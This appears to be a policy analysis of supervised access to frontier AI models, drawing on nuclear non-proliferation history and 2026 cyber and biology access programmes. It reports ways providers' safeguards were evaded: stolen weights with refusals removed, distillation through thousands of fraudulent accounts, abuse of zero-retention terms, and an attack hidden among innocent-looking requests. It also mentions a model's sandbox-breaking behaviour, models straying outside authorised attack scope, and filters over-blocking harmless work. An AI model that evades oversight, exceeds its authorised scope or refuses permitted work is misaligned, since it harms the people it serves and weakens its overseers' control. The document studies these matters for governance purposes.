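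Theft ends supervision of the stolen copy. The thief can remove the model's refusals, nobody logs its use, and there is no account to suspend. The thief needs computers to run it, but eight chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each can hold a terabyte of weights, and a company or government could easily obtain them. The main mitigating factor is that the stolen copy will fall behind as the developer improves its own.

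Nuclear secrets have leaked in a similar way. Urenco still had its centrifuge designs after A. Q. Khan took them to Pakistan, and Soviet spies copied secrets from the wartime American bomb programme. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) recounts that the philosopher Toby Ord cited that spying to argue that key AI ideas would leak even from a project with equally strict security. But Pakistan still had to build the centrifuges and find uranium, whereas stolen weights are a finished model that needs only chips and electricity to run.

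### What the provider keeps when it lends a model

A model is much easier to supervise than uranium if the developer never hands it over. A fuel supplier has to ship its product to the customer, and inspectors then see it only on visits and through cameras. Every request to a hosted model goes to the provider's computers, where the provider can record it and search for it later. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a search through 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states. The search found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have helped to cause harm.

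A model provider can also withdraw access much faster than a uranium supplier can. It can disable an account within seconds, whereas a reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it. The provider can also block one dangerous function and leave the rest of the model available. A uranium supplier that begins to distrust a customer cannot make the fuel it has already delivered less useful for weapons.

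These advantages support premise 3, that somebody is likely to notice misuse, and premise 4, that losing access would hurt. However, closing an account does not take back what the user already got from the model. A criminal keeps the program it wrote for him or its explanation of a software flaw. In this respect, giving someone access to a model is like training a foreign nuclear scientist, who keeps her knowledge after cooperation ends.

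The name on the record may also be wrong. Anthropic traced a grant application for poxvirus research to an account run by a reseller, which served more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, criminals stole a company's key to its AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the records would have pointed first to that company.

Some customers insist on zero data retention, terms under which the provider deletes requests and answers after processing them. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to ask for this. Software can still check each request as it arrives, but an investigator cannot go back and connect requests made weeks apart. Anthropic says that researchers linked to adversarial states avoided its controls by abusing these terms, among other methods, and it considers some data retention necessary to offer advanced biological capabilities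 safely.

### Customers who train a rival

Using Russian fuel at Bushehr does not teach Iran how to build a centrifuge, but a customer of an AI provider can train another model on the provider's answers, a technique called distillation. Answers that show step-by-step reasoning are especially useful for this. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. When a competitor does it without permission, the provider's supervised service has helped to create a model that the provider does not supervise.

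Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. They allegedly collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, although Anthropic does not sell access in China. Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, and a single request could look like ordinary data analysis. The campaigns became recognisable when coordinated accounts sent variations on the same request tens of thousands of times.

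In September 2026 Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five of them. The last column is calculated from those totals, treating "May to July" as three full months.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
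| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the exchanges to help train three versions of its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Anthropic could close each account immediately but could not cut off Alibaba itself, which greatly weakened its leverage.

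Anthropic had given American lawmakers a lower figure for Alibaba in an earlier letter. Lawfare reports that the company counted 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The two periods overlap, so adding the totals would count some exchanges twice.

All of these figures come from the company making the accusation, which competes with the accused developers and has lobbied for export controls that would hold them back. The three developers accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee. This makes the general pattern more believable, but OpenAI is also a competitor.

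The number of exchanges does not measure how much the Chinese models improved, which would require comparing a Qwen model with an otherwise identical one trained without Claude's answers. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that distillation could help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. If that is right, dangerous abilities can spread even if the original model refuses dangerous questions, and the new model does not inherit the original's safeguards.

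The campaigns are weaker evidence about closely vetted users, because they targeted models on general sale. Anthropic has seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Vetting should make distillation harder by reducing the number of accounts available. Spread over 200 accounts instead of 24,000, the 16 million exchanges in the February report would come to 80,000 per account, which a provider would almost certainly notice. But a vetted customer could still sell saved exchanges. Services that passed users' requests to Claude logged the exchanges, and SenseTime, another of the accused developers, bought them from data vendors.

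Safeguards at one company can also push distillers towards another. Zhipu tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Fable, Anthropic's most capable model on general sale, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Nuclear suppliers had a similar problem when a buyer could turn to a country with looser requirements.

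Two of the campaigns also exposed people who thought they were using Chinese models. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. One of these customers, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. An American company could therefore see the requests, but this could not have deterred the customer, who did not know they were going to Claude.

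### How quickly free models catch up

Even without distillation, other developers can reach the same abilities through their own research, and Sytsma expects the cost of doing so to keep falling. Premise 6, that no comparable unsupervised source is available, depends mainly on how long this takes. Researchers usually measure the lag by finding how much earlier a closed model first performed as well as a new open-weight model.

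Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for general capability. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5. The uncertainty ranges for those scores overlap heavily, so any single comparison is rough. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind.

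Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists that estimate along with earlier and later ones, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives another.

| Source and date | Abilities covered | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
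| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Assembling furniture from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro was five months behind. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network with no defenders trying to stop them. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not the leading model even then, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the leading models on this test.

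It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI's October estimate is for a newer model, GLM-5.3, and uses different tests, so it does not establish that the gap has widened again. AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

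Even a lead of a few months can give a provider leverage over people who want the best available tool. Suppose that a model's value to a tester doubles every year, which is an invented rate:

Value of the free model ÷ value of the supervised model = 0.5^(lag in months ÷ 12)

The free model is worth 79 per cent as much to her as the supervised one if it lags by four months, and 67 per cent if it lags by seven. If she lost her account, she would lose between a fifth and a third of the supervised model's value for as long as the lag lasted. She might accept monitoring to avoid that, but probably not a six-month vetting process.

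An attacker whose plan needs a fixed level of ability only has to wait for an open model to reach it. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six Firefox releases. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them in an update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to produce. Someone who wants to attack Firefox users this way gains little from a better closed model, so the threat of losing access to one would not deter him.

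Free models are also getting easier to run. In AISI's tests, an attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can repair flaws before a free model can exploit them. In the Firefox case, the developers had already written the fixes, but users were still at risk because updates reached them too slowly.

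### When harmful and harmless uses look the same

Seeing every request is useful only if the provider can tell what each one is for. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that this problem shapes arms control generally. If a technology's military uses look like its civilian ones, inspectors have to look closely to find a violation. If the technology is also deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces, looking closely reveals unrelated secrets. States are least likely to agree on inspections when both are true.

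Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched to 4 per cent, which suits a power station, or 90 per cent, which suits a bomb. Few companies enrich uranium, so inspections expose few unrelated secrets. Inspecting AI would be harder and would expose more such secrets. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the same chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors would have to judge whether an ability is dangerous, which is much harder than checking whether a substance is present.

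Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to build a collection of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones. He said he wanted to develop painkillers and antidepressants, but the collection could also have helped someone design paralysing compounds. Anthropic's biological filter let most of the work through because it was designed to block help with known weapons that could kill on a catastrophic scale. The company concluded that it could not reliably identify a user's intent in such highly technical work. It eventually banned the account for evading regional restrictions, which it could do without determining what the toxins were for.

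This makes seeing every request less useful to a provider. It can have a complete record of what a user asked and still not know whether he was doing anything wrong. Knowing the user's identity and job helps, but an insider like Ivins would have had a convincing explanation of both.

The secrecy problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe also affects supervised access. A provider that reads a security tester's requests may learn about every weakness in her client's network. If the provider promises not to keep the requests, the service becomes a better substitute for a model on her own computer, which supports premise 2. But the promise also weakens premise 3, because investigators have less to examine. Nuclear inspectors also have to protect commercial secrets, but they do not have to persuade thousands of private customers to accept supervision, many of whom could use something else.

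### Counting chips instead of files

Chips are physical, so inspectors can count them, as they can count cans of uranium. If a data centre should have 10,000 chips and has only 9,990, ten are missing.

Chip accounting is much better suited to stopping people from secretly building new models than to stopping them from running existing ones, because training takes far more chips. If training a leading model took 5,000 chips, half of the data centre's 10,000 chips would have to disappear, and even a careless inspector would notice. But if a stolen model runs on eight chips, inspectors would have to detect a loss of 0.08 per cent.

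Counting chips also does not show how they are used, since a data centre could use all 10,000 declared chips for forbidden work without any going missing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose continuous monitoring of electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, with inspectors visiting when something looks unusual. Across the 99 compliance mechanisms they studied in 33 arms control treaties, inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by one state to check another.

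Under the proposed scheme, unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation. The need for an accusation was an obstacle in Syria, where no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention ever requested a challenge inspection. But the automatic triggers would need frequent revision, because AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. The convention's inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have changed little. Staffing would also be difficult, since international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

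Inspectors may also find fewer traces of undeclared work on AI models. Enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can detect in environmental samples years later. Training a large model uses a lot of electricity, but so does running any other large data centre. A single stolen model running in an office would leave nothing distinctive to sample.

### Which nuclear lessons still apply

Critics of the nuclear analogy think these differences make it a poor guide to policy. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) argued that states act together against a global threat only after agreeing that it is credible, and that nobody had yet shown how AI could destroy the world. This is a serious objection to an international inspectorate, but a company can supervise its own customers without waiting for governments to agree.

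*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that AI has many more uses than nuclear technology and no essential ingredient that suppliers can withhold as they withhold enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them across borders, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. The article favors standards for particular uses, like those for aviation and medicines.

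The point about ingredients is strongest against attempts to stop others from building models and weaker against supervised access, because a provider can refuse access to a hosted model as long as it keeps the weights secure. Refusal matters only while the hosted model is better than the alternatives. Judging by the present lag, that may be a matter of months for any given ability.

AI Frontiers also observes that even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI increases gradually with its quality. This difference favours supervision of lawful users, because a company with last year's model will still want this year's, while a government that has built a bomb no longer needs help to get one. Each improvement renews the provider's leverage, but only over customers who benefit from having the latest version.

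Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers can use it to find concepts for describing rivalry between states, to identify policies that would fail for AI, and to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a persuasive defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not justify copying nuclear institutions. One useful lesson is that material accounting fails for weights, so developers need to protect the file before a theft instead of relying on an inventory to reveal one.

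The lessons about dependence apply to AI better than those about counting. Officials in Taiwan gave way in 1977 because they expected to need American fuel for decades, and a company that builds its business on a supervised model may be similarly reluctant to lose it. But the company depends less on its supplier, since it can switch to an open-weight model with some loss of quality. The warning from Brazil and Ariane therefore applies even more strongly to AI. In those cases, customers who distrusted their suppliers needed years to build an alternative, but Hugging Face switched models in the middle of an investigation.

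Rivals' suspicion is a problem for AI models as well as for nuclear material. Hatz cites research on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A government offered permanent access to somebody else's model could easily see the offer the same way, however good the monitoring was. The warning from Iraq's secret enrichment programme also applies to AI, because a supplier cannot tell from a customer's spotless record on a supervised service what that customer does with a model of its own.

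Nuclear history is a less reliable guide to individual criminals, because its evidence about motives comes mostly from governments. A state that wants foreign reactors must keep up a public relationship with its supplier for decades, while a criminal can keep an honest account under one name and break the law under another. Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he had broken into. These lawful payments added to the income he got from his victims but did not persuade him to stop.

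## Access programmes for cyber and biological capabilities in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic built programmes that require much more than a job title before they relax a model's refusals. A title alone is not enough because an extortionist who also collects bug bounties can call himself a security researcher with some justification. Both programmes began with small groups of cyber defenders, and by December individuals could apply to either.

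### How a tester applies to OpenAI

According to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, OpenAI was already banning accounts over attempts to automate malware campaigns when it announced plans for a trusted partner system in December 2025. The resulting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, started as a pilot in February 2026. OpenAI now runs it as Daybreak, with a Blue tier for most defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks, such as breaking into an employer's network to test it.

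If the security tester works for herself, OpenAI requires her to be at least 18, prove her identity, have a paid plan and register two secure ways of signing in, one of them a physical security key. Her account then stops accepting passwords and codes sent by text message, so a criminal cannot get into it with a stolen password. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval, and she can apply only for Blue.

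If an applicant works for a company, one of the company's administrators has to submit the application. OpenAI may ask about the company's cybersecurity abilities, the defensive work it plans and the account it will use. The form also includes a question about whether the work is for a government. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that these questions will not prevent all misuse, and says that they work in combination with its other safeguards.

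After approval, the administrator still has to turn on reduced refusals for particular employees or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the tester also has to switch them on herself. OpenAI allows her to use this access only on systems that she or her employer owns or has explicit permission to test. She may not resell the access or build it into a product for customers.

Automated monitors look for suspicious activity while users work. Daybreak does not entitle them to zero data retention. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber, the most permissive model, must also come from approved internet addresses.

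OpenAI can withdraw access even from people who have done nothing wrong. For example, individuals who joined before it required security keys had until 1 October to get one or lose access. The identity check makes the threat of withdrawal more serious, because a banned tester would need somebody else's documents to return under another name. In the choice model, the check raises A, the value of the access the tester would lose.

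### What each tier adds

In April the most trusted customers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less security work. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it could also analyse compiled programs without their source code. Defenders can use this to check whether a suspicious file is malware, but it can also help attackers look for flaws in someone else's product. OpenAI offered the model first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It warned that it might limit use where it had little information about the user or their purpose, such as when a customer reached the model through another company's platform.

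Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models. That month OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack, and published the results in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

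| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI built this test from requests that ordinary models refuse, so the test understates how much Blue helps with everyday defence, where Blue removes a layer of filters. For advanced testing, however, a Blue member gets hardly more than a member of the public. OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risks, but considers wide access for defenders crucial. It is relying on premise 5, that access restrains forbidden work at least as much as it helps it.

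Access to GPT-6 Astra follows the same pattern. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that vetted Daybreak members got the model first in September, and that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, apologised to paying users who complained. At the end of November, Astra still had its standard safeguards for the public and for most Blue members. It refused less only for customers with Red approval and for Blue members working in an account that also had it. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, requires Red approval in every case.

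Users need a further approval on top of Red to use GPT-6 Cyber, which launched on 5 November. OpenAI rates its cyber capabilities as "Critical", compared with "High" for GPT-5.6-Cyber. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks in one test of remote attacks, while Astra with Blue refused them all. OpenAI also tested whether the models would stay within the limits that a tester had set on which services to attack. GPT-6 Cyber did so 99.93 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6-Cyber 94.49 per cent. An attack on the wrong system can therefore be the model's mistake, which makes it harder for the provider to infer from a log that the user meant harm.

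### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic started with a much smaller group, giving about 50 organisations, mostly American companies, access to Claude Mythos Preview in April through its Project Glasswing programme. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026) reported that about 150 more joined in June, from over 15 countries. They included hospitals and operators of power grids and water systems.

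That month Anthropic also released Fable 5 to the public. Fable and the restricted Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. If its filters block a request about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60 per cent fewer cyber requests than the previous version in early testing. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If that is true, most of the requests the old filters blocked were harmless, and many lawful users got a worse model without any gain in safety.

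People who need the less restricted versions can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which absorbed Glasswing in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes its terms as of early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
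| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

An individual applicant shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, a contractor, stores these images for Anthropic, which can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal.

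Red Team Access requires much more evidence. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also publish information about its services and supply a recent contract, report or client reference. Every applicant for this tier must attest that it carries out background checks. A false letterhead, like the one Larry Wayne Harris used to order plague bacteria, would not meet these requirements, but a patient group with money and front companies, like Aum Shinrikyo, might still pass.

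Anthropic requires members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. For Mythos models, Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Anthropic tested the tiers on ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations and had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt each five times. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results. Without membership, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model succeeded in 34, or 68 per cent. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest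 AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6 per cent of the time with no safeguards.

The filters still block some activities in the Red Team tier, such as deploying ransomware. But they offered no protection against a dishonest member carrying out the operations in this test. Anthropic is relying instead on its vetting of applicants, its monitoring and members' fear of losing access, so premises 3 and 4 matter most where the model is most permissive.

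A third arrangement lets customers benefit from Mythos without giving it instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product that scans a customer's code with Mythos and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask Mythos to write an attack. This reduces the assistance effect but does not remove it, because other companies may use the same code and have the same flaws.

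### Biology

Fable's filters block most biological research tasks, and Opus 5 answers those requests instead. Organisations that need fuller access can apply for Mythos through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for cybersecurity work does not relax the biological safeguards. Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 per cent fewer biological requests than its predecessor, compared with 60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity.

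OpenAI described a similar arrangement when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It planned to offer a less restricted version to vetted customers who already worked in biodefence or the life sciences and had adequate biosafety and security controls.

The case for giving defenders early access is weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company that learns of a flaw can send every customer a fix, sometimes within days. Developing a vaccine may take years after a scientist learns how a virus could become more dangerous, and that knowledge could do harm in the meantime. Biological programmes therefore have to rely more on keeping dangerous help away from people who might misuse it.

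Biological programmes have one advantage over cyber programmes because biologists eventually need a laboratory and materials, while security testers can do all their work on a computer. In the United States, anyone who handles the most dangerous pathogens already needs official approval, and an AI provider could ask for proof of it.

### When the US government chose the customers

In June 2026 the US government briefly took partial control over who could use new models. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes three measures. One was an executive order, signed by President Trump, that let officials examine the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release. The order called developers' participation voluntary, and officials had not finished working out the process.

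Anthropic faced restrictions much closer to a ban. Days after it announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a government directive barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone to comply. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fable 5, the version with stricter safeguards, stayed offline.

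On the same day, OpenAI said that the administration had asked it to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration approved, initially about 20. OpenAI complied, but said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were deciding company by company, with no law, process or oversight. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and an executive at an AI security company, disputed the reason for the ban. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. If he was right, premise 6 was already false for Fable, and the ban mostly took a tool away from people who obeyed the rules.

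The strictest limits were temporary. OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak by August, and Fable later returned to general sale. But American officials still help Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic's foreign customers had also lost access without misusing anything, which gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models that nobody can switch off.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

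The best evidence for these programmes is the number of software flaws that defenders have found. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical severity. According to ETV Bharat, the figures come from 33 reports covering only some of the partners, and the partners classified their findings differently. Anthropic thinks the true total is higher.

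OpenAI staff used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser, all of which Mozilla rated high severity. The model also produced working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown.

A software flaw remains useful to criminals until someone repairs it and users install the repair. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* reports 1,094 confirmed serious flaws in open-source software after Glasswing's first month, but only 97 patches. That left 997 flaws available to any criminal who could find them. The article attributes the delay to a shortage of people to review repairs, and a model better at finding flaws would only add to their backlog.

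Reports about the later discoveries conflict. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a claim that the owners had patched all the flaws OpenAI reported. ETV Bharat says Mozilla had begun adding fixes, with others still in progress, which seems more likely so soon after the launch. OpenAI had earlier credited a scanning tool, Codex Security, with helping to fix more than 3,000 serious flaws. It published that figure on the day it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, so those fixes should not be credited to that model.

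Epoch AI looked at a public register of flaws instead of the providers' own figures. In June the register gained more than 3.5 times as many high- or critical-severity entries as in any month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The timing suggests that AI helped find them, though the register does not separate the work of vetted users from that of people using ordinary models.

If repairs keep up, they could make attacks less profitable even for criminals who never apply for access, the effect that seemed most promising in the choice model.

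### Why banned accounts are hard to interpret

Providers' reports of misuse are the obvious source of evidence for a change in motives. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers claimed to work for a security company and hid the harmful work among requests that looked ordinary individually.

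Anthropic noticed the campaign in September, investigated it for about ten days, closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations. Its monitoring detected the misuse but did not deter it. A state's hackers are hard to deter because they can open new accounts and rarely have to fear prosecution at home.

The campaign is weaker evidence about vetted users because the attackers used an ordinary product. The Cyber Verification Program would have asked them to prove that their security company existed. A provider's reports of misuse also leave out the people whom monitoring deterred, because a criminal who decides not to open an account after reading that the provider keeps logs leaves nothing to report.

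Simple arithmetic shows how little a count of banned accounts reveals:

Accounts banned = people attempting misuse × share who use this provider × share detected

In this example, which uses invented figures, a provider bans 100 accounts in the year before it offers supervised access. The other rows show four possible outcomes for the following year.

| | People attempting misuse | Use this provider | Detected | Accounts banned |
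|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year before | 1,000 | 50% | 20% | 100 |
| Half give up crime | 500 | 50% | 20% | 50 |
| Half of its criminal users move to open-weight models | 1,000 | 25% | 20% | 50 |
| Criminals hide their work better | 1,000 | 50% | 10% | 50 |
| Half give up crime and monitoring improves | 500 | 50% | 40% | 100 |

The provider knows only the figures in the last column. A fall to 50 could mean that the offer worked, that it moved the problem elsewhere or that the monitors were missing more. The figure could also stay at 100 even if the offer had worked very well. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's statement in November, reported by UA.News, that attempts to misuse its models had increased. OpenAI may have had more criminal users, more users of every kind or better monitors.

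Membership figures also provide little information. OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, but outsiders can't judge the vetting from that alone. They would also need to know how many people applied, how many OpenAI refused and how many it later removed. The Federal Select Agent Program publishes figures of this kind for American laboratories every year.

### A study that could measure motives

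A better study would compare people who have supervised access with similar people who are still waiting for it. Red Team applicants already wait longer than Anthropic intends because demand is high. Independent researchers could draw lots to decide the order in which the provider admits applicants who have passed the checks, and use those still waiting as the comparison group. Because the order would be random, the two groups should be equally honest at the start, which was never true of the countries that received nuclear help and those that did not.

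The researchers should draw lots among organisations, not individuals, because a tester with access could run requests for a colleague without it. Urgent cases, such as a hospital under attack, should get access without waiting for the draw.

The main measure would be how much each group uses open-weight models for security work. Participants could agree to have software on their work computers record which models they run, and answer an anonymous survey about the models they use at home. If use of open-weight models falls among those admitted but not among those waiting, the difference is the substitution effect. People who know they will soon be admitted might put off setting up an open-weight model, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. The researchers could check for this by including some applicants with a much longer wait.

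Misuse itself would be much harder to measure because it is rare among professionals. A standard formula gives the number of people needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm:

People in each group = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

A study comparing people with and without access would need about 353 people in each group to detect a fall from 40 to 30 per cent in the share who use open-weight models. To detect a fall in misuse from 1 person in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, it would need about 47,000 in each group. Assigning access by lot to whole organisations instead of individuals would raise both numbers, because colleagues tend to behave alike. These programmes already have enough members to study whether access replaces the use of open-weight models, but probably not enough to study misuse directly.

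A second experiment could separate the effect of deterrence from that of blocking. Each time members signed in, the provider would remind a random half of them that it logs their work and investigates anything outside their approved use. It would monitor and filter both halves identically, so if the reminded members made fewer requests outside their approved use, fear of detection could explain the difference, but the filters could not. The researchers would also have to check whether the reminded members had started using open-weight models more, since the reminder might only have moved the misuse to those models.

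The provider could test leverage similarly, by giving a random group of members something extra to lose, such as a larger monthly allowance. If premise 4 is right, that group should break the rules less often than members with the ordinary allowance.

Nearly everyone in these experiments would be honest, since few extortionists volunteer for research. The study would therefore need to recruit people more likely to be tempted, such as freelance bug hunters without steady work. Few would admit that they had considered selling a flaw to a gang, but one survey method does not require them to. Half of the participants see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four and a fifth, which says that they have considered selling a flaw to a gang. If the first half average 2.10 true statements and the second half 2.16, about 6 per cent have considered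 it. These estimates are imprecise, so this part of the study would need thousands of participants.

The events of June allow an easier test. Fable 5's users lost the model because of a government directive, not because of anything they had done. Researchers could compare these users' use of open-weight models before, during and after the withdrawal. But other closed models remained available, and any new open-weight release in the same weeks would make the result harder to interpret.

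### The power to refuse

Being refused access hurts applicants even if they never intended any harm. A security company without the best models has to compete with rivals that have them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets individuals apply for its Red tier, which excludes freelancers however skilled they are. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

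The companies also have a financial interest in who gets access. They sell access to the restricted models, and both were considering going public in 2026. Axios observed that selective access lets them keep hacking tools away from criminals while still making money from the tools. A provider could be tempted to admit a large customer with weak security or turn away a small competitor, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from an honest judgement about risk.

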